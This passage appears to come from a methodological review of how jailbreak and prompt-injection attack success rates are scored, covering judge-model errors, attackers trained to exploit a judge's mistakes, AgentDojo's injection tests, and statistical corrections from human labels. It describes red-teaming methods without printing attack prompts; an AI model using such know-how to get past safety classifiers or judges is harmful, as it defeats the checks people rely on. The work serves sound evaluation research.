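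If the second judge re-scores every stored response, it also finds the 5 missed successes, and the ASR is 45%. Re-scoring both successes and failures, as GPT-5.4 did with responses from AgentRedBench, reveals errors in both directions. But the original judge still influenced which responses exist, because the search stopped at 20 wrong names and may have dropped conversations that were about to work.

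To see those effects, the library has to rerun the attack with a different in-loop judge. If the search now continues past each wrong name, it might find the right one for 12 more novels, bringing the total to 57. However, the swap can change both whether the in-loop judge shares the final judge's mistakes and how well it guides the attack. If the ASR falls, either the old figure was inflated or the new judge gave poor guidance.

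### HarmBench's two classifiers

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to build a held-out judge into a benchmark. It has two classifiers. Researchers may use the validation classifier to check an attack's progress, but they may not optimise an attack directly against the test classifier, which calculates the final ASR.

The two classifiers have different base models, Mistral 7B for validation and Llama 2 13B for testing. But the validation classifier was trained on half of the test classifier's training examples, which GPT-4 had labelled. Any systematic mistake in GPT-4's labels could therefore have passed into both classifiers.

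Mazeika and colleagues report that the validation classifier made 51 errors on their human-labelled responses and the test classifier made 41, with 26 in common. They conclude that the two are distinct enough to keep the test result valid. But with 600 labelled responses, independent classifiers would have shared only three or four errors:

$$\frac{51\times 41}{600}\approx 3.5$$

The test classifier was wrong on about half of the responses that the validation classifier got wrong, and on only 3% of the rest. The first figure is uncertain because the paper also reports that the validation classifier agreed with people 88.6% of the time, which would mean 68 errors instead of 51 and lower the figure to 38%.

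A holdout like this still helps. In the earlier worked example, a search of 100 attempts per goal produced about 36 false successes. If the final judge repeats half of the in-loop judge's errors, about 18 of them remain. Half is only a rough estimate, because the 26 shared errors include wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances, and they come from a general sample of attacks, not from responses that the validation classifier helped select.

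### Changing the judge inside the search

The modest fall in ASR that Chouldechova and colleagues found when a separate scorer picked the response comes from an experiment with 100 requests and 49 responses to each. The scorer chose one response, *R*\*, for the judge *J* to grade. In the comparison, *J* graded all 49 itself and counted the request as a success if it accepted any of them. The ASR had to be at least as high in the comparison, because

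$$J(R^*)\le \max_k J(R_k)$$

A small gap therefore means that when the judge accepted any response, it usually also accepted the one the scorer rated highest. Such agreement is expected from two models trained in the same way, so the gap mainly measures how similar they are. The scorer also didn't influence the responses, since all 49 already existed when it selected one.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and varied the in-loop judge, which gives feedback during the search. The HarmBench classifier, which took no part in the search, scored the results. The ASR hardly depended on the in-loop judge when a goal counted as met if any of 25 responses passed. When only the response that the in-loop judge had ranked highest counted, more capable judges led to a higher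 ASR.

The researchers conclude that the in-loop judge affects which prompt is selected but not how good the prompts are, so attackers don't need to pay for an expensive judge. This is good evidence that poor feedback does little harm to PAIR within 25 attempts. It is weaker evidence about coupling, because the HarmBench classifier never guided a search that it also scored. When the classifier selects the successes from 25 responses, its false positives can also accumulate, whichever judge was in the loop. The figure for the top-ranked response is the cleaner holdout, because one judge selects the response and a different one grades it.

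In *TROJail*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the judge used in training, where it is under greater optimization pressure. They used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to elicit harmful answers in conversations of up to five turns. HarmBench's test classifier supplied the reward and was also used to calculate the reported ASR, which HarmBench's rules don't allow. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench's requests within three tries.

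When the researchers trained the attacker on Llama Guard 3 instead, the ASR was 68.5%, and with the much smaller ShieldGemma it was 38.5%. The final judge was apparently still the HarmBench classifier. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drops to the replacements being smaller and worse at assessing harm, which is plausible, especially for ShieldGemma. But the ASR would also have dropped if the original attacker had learned some of the HarmBench classifier's mistakes and the others had not. Each replacement both changed the quality of the in-loop judge and removed the coupling, so the two explanations can't be separated.

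### Changing the final judge

The same paper also changed the final judge but kept the attacker that was trained on the HarmBench classifier. The table gives ASRs, in per cent, against Llama 3.1 8B for TROJail and three rival attacks.

| Attack | HarmBench classifier | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | 84.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 99.5 |
| X-Teaming | 77.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 95.5 |
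| MTSA | 63.5 | 57.5 | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| ActorAttack | 59.0 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 91.5 |

TROJail's ASR held up better than those of the other methods when a different judge replaced the HarmBench classifier. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, TROJail's ASR fell 2 points, while the others fell 6 to 10.5. With Gemini, it rose 4.5 points, while the others fell 11 to 20.5. If TROJail had mostly learned to exploit the HarmBench classifier, its ASR should have fallen more than the others did. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the gains reflect real jailbreaking ability rather than a bias in the judge, and this comparison supports that conclusion better than the high ASRs alone.

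It isn't conclusive, because training can also produce errors that several judges all miss, as Zhou found in mathematics. The GPT-5.1 column is weaker evidence than the Gemini one because HarmBench's classifier was trained on GPT-4's labels, and a later model from the same company may share some of GPT-4's tendencies.

In the same table, ActorAttack's ASR rises from 38.5% with Gemini as the judge to 91.5% with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier. ActorAttack also overtakes MTSA under Qwen3Guard. TROJail ranks first under all four judges, so the choice of judge does not change which attack appears strongest.

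*All you need to break LLMs is Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (June 2026) ran a similar test, with a less reassuring result for its attack. It trained the attacker on StrongREJECT's scores. To check for judge hacking, it also used the HarmBench classifier to score the attacks before and after training, with 512 responses to each of 40 requests not used in training. The table shows ASRs in per cent.

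| Target | StrongREJECT, before → after training | HarmBench classifier, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 53 → 90 | 90 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 → 97 | 95 → 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a detector | 30 → 65 | 65 → 70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50 → 80 | 88 → 88 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 25 → 72 | 50 → 60 |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers and a detector | 20 → 57 | 30 → 35 |
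| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 23 → 45 | 33 → 53 |
| Llama 3 8B with continuous adversarial training | 23 → 53 | 28 → 53 |

The paper correctly says that the improvements persist on most targets (seven of eight), but their size depends on the judge. The average gain is 33 points with StrongREJECT and 10 points with the HarmBench classifier.

Much of that shrinkage may not come from judge hacking. The HarmBench classifier gave the untrained attack success rates of 90% and 95% on the two undefended Qwen models, which left little room for improvement. It also gave the untrained attack higher success rates than StrongREJECT did on all eight targets. With 512 responses per request, even a low false-positive rate could have inflated those starting figures. The two targets with adversarial training started low under both judges, and their gains were nearly the same under each, at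 22 and 30 points with StrongREJECT and 20 and 25 with HarmBench.

The results for the two targets with Circuit Breakers look more suspicious. There, the HarmBench classifier counted more successes than StrongREJECT before training and fewer afterwards (60% against 72%, and 35% against 57%). This reversal would appear if the attacker had learned errors specific to StrongREJECT, whereas a fixed difference in strictness can't produce it. An annotator had already found that most of the untrained attack's successes against Circuit Breakers were false. Still, the differences after training are 5 and 9 requests out of 40, and the HarmBench classifier may have missed some real successes.

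### When the ranking turns over

Nguyen and colleagues found reversals well beyond the translation attack that scored 96.0% under one judge and 2.7% under another. Their counts, summed over three targets, give the following ASRs in per cent. The columns show the scores from a refusal-phrase list, a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model prompted with the StrongREJECT instructions.

| Attack | Phrase list | Classifier | Qwen3 |
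|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |

Apart from the last attack, which scored low with every judge, Qwen3's ranking is almost exactly the reverse of the phrase list's. A team that used the first column to choose an attack for its safety tests would pick the one that Qwen3 scored as nearly useless.

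Coupling can't explain most of the differences between judges. As far as the paper describes, neither the phrase list nor the classifier guided any of the searches. The Qwen3 model that served as a final judge also guided PAIR, so coupling should have raised PAIR's score under Qwen3, but PAIR ranked sixth there and second under the other two judges. The same Qwen3 model wrote the persuasive prompts, which ranked first under Qwen3 and near the bottom under the phrase list. This could reflect a link between attacker and judge, or persuasion could draw out the detailed answers that score well under the StrongREJECT instructions. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

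The paper also reports that DeepInception and rewriting swapped places on Vicuna. This happened because the researchers had changed how many responses each attack could generate and how rewriting organised its search, not because of the judge.

In a separate experiment with no attack, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. The phrase list counted all 50 requests as successes, and Qwen3 counted half of them. In the main benchmark, where the model presumably answered each undisguised request once, both judges had reported 0%. The judges agreed after one response and differed by 50 points after 100, although neither had been used to steer an attack.

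### Why the results disagree

Some judges don't check whether a harmful response answers the request. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by pairing requests with harmful responses to other requests, which should count as failed attacks. A refusal-phrase list got 35% of these right, Llama Guard 73%, the GPT-4 judge from PAIR 79% and the HarmBench classifier 93%. Xiong and colleagues suspect Qwen3Guard has the same weakness. In its strict mode it agreed with GPT-4o on 54% to 70% of responses, while the HarmBench classifier agreed on 82% to 95%. Switching between judges that take the request into account tends to change the ASR by a few percentage points, or perhaps twenty, but switching to a judge that ignores the request can change it by fifty.

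How much the choice of judge matters depends on what the target writes. Among the judges considered for training the June 2026 attack, a classifier called Aegis accepted empty responses, and two versions of Llama Guard gave high scores to the gibberish that Circuit Breakers produces. Those faults would rarely show up on a target that only refuses politely or complies in full.

Long searches widen the gap between judges, as the experiment with 100 repeats shows, and training on a judge's scores can widen it further. But optimizing heavily against a judge doesn't always produce a large gap. TROJail trained on its judge's scores, and its results still held up when other judges scored the attacks.

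Similar judges give closer scores, but those scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Two models trained in the same way, like the scorer and judge that Chouldechova and colleagues compared, may agree because they make the same mistakes.

How much a change of judge matters also depends on the question a study asks. Biroli labelled responses from a grid of 400 requests, with 100 randomly altered versions of each request and 300 answers to each version, or 12 million answers for one model. Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier disagreed about which requests were ever answered, but the paper's main prediction, about how the ASR grows with the number of attempts, held with either judge's labels. The shape of a curve, like the identity of the strongest attack, can stay the same even when a different judge changes every value on the curve.

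### Separating coupling from plain judge error

Most of these studies can't show how much judge error comes from coupling between the attack and the judge. Biroli's disturbances were random and did not depend on earlier verdicts, so coupling did not cause any judge errors there. The same is true of the repeated requests to Llama 2. In studies where a judge did guide the attack, the replacement judge also differed in strictness or capability.

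An experiment could separate the two by having several judges guide searches and then having every one of those judges score the results of every search. Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the ASR when judge *i* guides the search and judge *j* scores it. With two judges, the coupling effect is

$$D=\big[A(1,1)-A(1,2)\big]-\big[A(2,1)-A(2,2)\big]$$

Suppose the library's first judge guides a search and gives it 80%, while the second judge gives the same responses 50%. This 30-point gap overstates the coupling, because the first judge also gives higher scores to a search it didn't guide. When the second judge guides a search, the first judge gives it 65% and the second gives it 55%, a gap of 10 points. *D* is the difference between the two gaps, or 20 points. It is also the sum of the advantages that each judge gives to its own search, so the average advantage is 10 points. Constant differences in the judges'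 strictness and in how well they guide an attack cancel out.

Xiong and colleagues nearly had such a result. They scored the attacker trained on the HarmBench classifier with several judges, and attackers trained on other judges with the HarmBench classifier. For a first estimate, they lacked only GPT-5.1's score for the attacker trained on Llama Guard. The HarmBench classifier gave its own attacker 84.5%, 2 points more than GPT-5.1's 82.5%, and gave the Llama Guard attacker 68.5%. If GPT-5.1 gave the Llama Guard attacker 66.5%, the gap would be 2 points for both attackers, with no sign of coupling. If GPT-5.1 gave it 76%, the HarmBench classifier's scores would favour its own attacker by 9.5 points relative to the other.

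A positive *D* still isn't proof of judge error. If one judge counts any attempt to comply and the other requires working content, each search will find more responses that its own judge correctly counts under its own criterion. *D* also shrinks when scores approach 100%, as they do in the Qwen3Guard column. Human labels based on one written criterion would address both problems. People would label a random sample of responses from every search, including those the judge rejected, without knowing which judge had guided the search. The researchers could then compare a judge's false-positive rate across searches. Suppose the judge accepted 2% of the responses people labeled as failures from a search without feedback, 3% from a search guided by another judge and 12% from its own. The 2% would be the judge's ordinary error rate, and most of the rise to 12% would be due to coupling.

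A fair comparison would give every search the same goals, target and number of attempts. Each search should also use all its attempts and keep every response, so that a judge's early mistake doesn't remove later responses from the record. Using HarmBench's two classifiers and an unrelated prompted model as judges would show how much protection a similar held-out judge gives compared with a dissimilar one.

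The experiment would need to be larger than most existing ones. With 50 goals and ASRs around 60%, *D* could have a standard error of up to about 14 points if the four scores varied independently, and 200 goals would cut that to 7. Using the same goals and responses for both judges should reduce it further. Attackers trained on a judge would also need several training runs each, because the same training can produce judge hacking in one run but not the next, as Zhou found with a Gemma model.

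## How can human labels and checks without a judge correct the rate?

Some attack goals leave a trace when they are met, such as a secret code in the response or a transfer in a bank record. A short program can find that trace, so researchers can score these goals without relying on anyone's opinion. For other goals, researchers can have people label a sample of the responses the attack produced, then use those labels to estimate how far off the judge's count is.

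### Checking what the target did

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave AI agents simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The attacker uses indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. Each of the 27 attack goals has a hand-written function that inspects the accounts afterwards and returns success or failure. Pairing these goals with ordinary user tasks gave 629 test cases.

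The researchers avoided a model judge because planted text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model that evaluates the agent's work. Such text doesn't affect a fixed function in this way.

The functions can be too strict. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did one of these but never both, so the attack scored 0%. *AgentArmor* (2025) adds that a typo in an email address turns a success into a failure. If the goal is to forward all unread emails, forwarding most of them also counts as a failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) therefore reports a second, relaxed rate that includes harmful calls with wrong or incomplete details.

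A correct verdict of failure can still mislead. In the same paper, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 never succeeded under the default instructions, but the logs showed that the agent often put off financial actions because details were missing. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act. AgentDojo also lets researchers check whether the agent can do the attack task at all, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes. They give the agent the attack goal openly, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent still can't do the task, a failed attack provides little evidence about its defences.

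Other functions are too lenient. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a filter on Agent Security Bench, and the ASR fell from 69% to 16%. They attribute the remaining 16% to the benchmark's rule that any call to a listed tool is a success, even if the tool does something harmless. A fixed function applies a flawed criterion every time, so the flaw distorts the ASR as much as it would with a model judge.

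### Planted secrets and bad markers

*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) applies a similar idea to chatbots. Its platform pits an attacker against a defence. The target can look up fictitious account numbers, override codes and a hidden system secret. A model judge may mistake an account number the target made up for a leak, but a program can check it against the list of planted numbers.

The library could put a random code next to each ending in the chatbot's confidential notes. A response that contains the code must have drawn on the notes. However, the check would miss a response that names the niece without including the code.

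ACEA also lets participants declare "evidence markers", which decide a round without a model judge. The platform records which marker matched, so others can check the verdict, but it accepts the markers as stated. Suppose the attacker's team declares the niece's name, Clara, as its marker. If the attacker asks whether Clara did it and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss whether Clara did it, the marker matches even though the chatbot refused. A search guided by this marker would soon produce prompts that mention every character by name, and rerunning the check would confirm each false success.

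*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a real case in which a testing tool reported many successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that the pattern-matching scorers in most such tools count about 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes. If 5% of attempts really succeed, only 14% of the reported successes are real.

A good marker is something the attacker can't supply and the target wouldn't produce by chance. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) corrects for chance by running the target on the same documents without the attack and subtracting the rate at which the behaviour still appears. This would not catch refusals that quote the attack, because the target has no attack to quote in those runs.

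Some attempts leave nothing to check, because the call failed or the provider blocked the response. *Agentic Security* found that testing tools often record these as failed attacks. That makes the target look safer than it is if providers mostly block responses in which the attack was working. Counting these attempts separately gives a range for the success rate. If 100 attempts include 40 successes, 50 failures and 10 blocked responses, the true rate is between 40% and 50%.

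Many jailbreak goals have no usable marker, since no string of text proves that advice is harmful. ACEA uses a model to judge open-ended harm, and Shen and colleagues say readers should treat those scores as estimates. They also can't name the judge in their experiments, because the platform did not record it. They say only that it was a different model from the attacker and the defence, so readers can't check whether it belonged to the same family as either.

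### Correcting the rate from a labelled sample

Suppose the library runs an automated attack on 200 novels and keeps the final response from each search. The judge accepts 160 and rejects 40, so the ASR is 80%. People who know the novels then read a random 50 of the accepted responses and all 40 rejected ones. They confirm 35 of the 50 acceptances (70%) and find 2 real successes among the rejections (5%). The corrected rate is

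$$0.8\times 0.70+0.2\times 0.05=0.57$$

The labels are a sample, so this figure is uncertain. Let *w* be the share of responses that the judge accepted, *p* the share of labelled acceptances that were real successes, and *r* the same share for labelled rejections. The standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{w^2\,p(1-p)}{50}+\frac{(1-w)^2\,r(1-r)}{40}+\frac{w(1-w)(p-r)^2}{200}}\approx 0.055$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 46% to 68%. The last term accounts for uncertainty from the choice of novels. For these 200 novels alone, the interval would be about 49% to 65%.

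The library could have used its 90 labels better. If people had labelled 90 responses at random and ignored the judge, the interval would have been slightly narrower, at 47% to 67%. Labelling 80 acceptances and 10 rejections would have narrowed it to about 48% to 66%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the acceptances. But if the judge often rejected real successes, people could easily fail to notice after labelling only 10 rejections.

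In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also compared corrected judge scores with human labels alone, using a different correction. On a benchmark of chatbot conversations, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected scores more precise than the human labels alone, but on an easier benchmark, one judge was.

### Scaling by precision

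A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. In the library example, this gives 0.8 × 0.70 = 56%, which is one percentage point too low because it leaves out the two successes the judge missed.

Multiplying the measured ASR by the judge's precision gives the true success rate times the judge's recall, so this correction works only if the judge misses few real successes. Gao recommends it for the HarmBench classifier but warns that it can't correct for low recall. In Gao's data, it lowers the classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% that people found, but leaves the prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge's rate at about 8%.

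People therefore need to label rejections too. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) used one judge to build its dataset and another for the final results, and had people check equal numbers of acceptances and rejections from each. The judges agreed with people on 94% and 98% of these samples. All the errors were false successes, so the judges' precision was lower than their agreement, at about 88% and 96%. People found no missed successes in the samples, though the paper warns that there may be some outside them.

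Multiplying by precision corrects too much for searches that keep several accepted responses per goal, as Best-of-N can. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* instead uses a formula equivalent to this one:

$$1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}(1-\hat p)^{n_i}$$

Here *B* is the number of goals, *n*ᵢ is the number of accepted responses for goal *i*, and *p̂* is the precision estimated from up to 100 labels per attack. The formula treats the judge's errors as independent, so the result can be too high if false successes cluster on certain goals. Estimating precision from a small sample biases the result slightly low, because the result rises more slowly as precision increases. The paper therefore does not treat the result as a guaranteed minimum.

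### Why borrowed error rates fail

Researchers often already know a judge's error rates from a validation set and would like to reuse them. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who described it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in one step, by taking the earlier formula for the expected ASR, TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*), and solving it for the true success rate *a*:

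$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose the library's judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% on an ordinary validation set. The estimator then raises the rate from 80% to (0.80 − 0.05)/0.90, or 83%, although the true rate is around 57%.

The formula is sound, but the error rates no longer apply. Judging by the labels, about 48 of the 160 acceptances and 38 of the 40 rejections are failures. The judge accepted 48 of 86 failures, an FPR of about 56%, and 112 of 114 successes, a TPR of 98%. With these rates, the estimator also gives 57%.

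Repeated attempts alone could explain the rise. With a false positive rate of 5% per response and independent errors, the judge has a 56% chance of wrongly accepting at least one response in 16 attempts. The validation set measures errors on single responses, but the final responses are those on which the search stopped.

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimator because it still works when real successes are more common in the test than in the validation set. The library's method would fail in that case if its labels came from the validation set. However, the estimator requires the judge's error rates to stay the same, and searching for responses that the judge accepts changes those rates. Either method works if the labels come from random samples of the attack's own accepted and rejected responses.

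The choice of method makes a large difference for the ATTCK-R attack. As calculated earlier, correcting its ASR of 70.6% with the judge's error rates gives about 80%. But in the labels that Rahman and colleagues collected, 87% of the judge's acceptances and 11% of its rejections were real violations. Applying those shares, as in the library example, lowers the ASR to about 65%. Both figures fall outside the paper's own range of 68% to 73%. They are rough, because the labels combine mild and severe violations and only a severe one counts as a successful attack.

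Borrowed error rates can also reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

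The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The gap between its true positive rate and false positive rate was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. The estimator divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any mistake in those rates. The same problem could distort a comparison of two attacks or two targets, so each attack or target needs its own labels.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the judge's rate on all responses and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a sample. For the library, people overturn 30% of the acceptances and 5% of the rejections, so the result is again 57%:

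$$0.80-0.8\times 0.30+0.2\times 0.05=0.57$$

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With a useless judge, it relies on the human labels alone. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true difference.

The 57% covers only the final responses, so none of these methods recovers successes that the search missed because of the judge's earlier errors. The library could find some of the successes the judge wrongly rejected by also sampling responses from earlier in each search.

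### Limits of human labels

Human annotators make mistakes too. In one of Gao's checks, two annotators independently labelled 80 harmful responses that judges had misclassified as harmless, and agreed on 75. In two of the five disagreements, a refusal at the start of the response had misled one annotator, as it had the judges.

Errors like these matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose labellers mislabel 5% of real successes and 5% of real failures. If they label 57% of responses as successes, the true rate is about 58%. If they label 10% as successes, the true rate is only about 6%, and nearly half of the success labels are wrong.

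Experts make fewer errors on technical content, but their time is expensive. The hired labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* first had to pass a quiz of ten labelled examples. A quiz can test whether people understand the rating scale, but not whether they would notice an error in a chemical procedure. One compromise is to have ordinary labellers set aside the plain refusals and experts read the rest. For the library, the experts would be people who know how each novel ends.

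Labellers can also be swayed by what they see alongside the response. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw the original request but not the attack prompt, so the attacker's framing couldn't influence them. But some responses make sense only with the prompt. For example, a labeller can't tell that "Yes, exactly" gives away the ending without seeing that the attacker had just asked whether the niece did it. Labellers could record a verdict before seeing the attack prompt and another after.

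Hiding the judge's verdict from labellers is sensible, because they may defer to it. Leaving it off the screen is not enough if labellers know they are reading only responses the judge accepted. Mixing in rejected responses in random order hides the verdict and also supplies the labels that the correction needs.

### What to report

Gao asks for the judge's precision and recall on human-labelled responses from the same data, and Chouldechova and colleagues ask for its performance on each target and attack. For an automated attack, readers also need to know how the search used its judge. A published ASR should therefore come with:

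- the names and versions of the in-loop judge and the final judge, even if they are the same
- the rule for stopping a search and for choosing which response to score
- the maximum number of attempts per goal and the number actually made
- any model family, training data or authors that the attacker, target, judges, goals and success criteria have in common
- the final judge's precision for each attack and target, with the number of labels and the share of rejections that were real successes
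- the number of attempts that nobody could score
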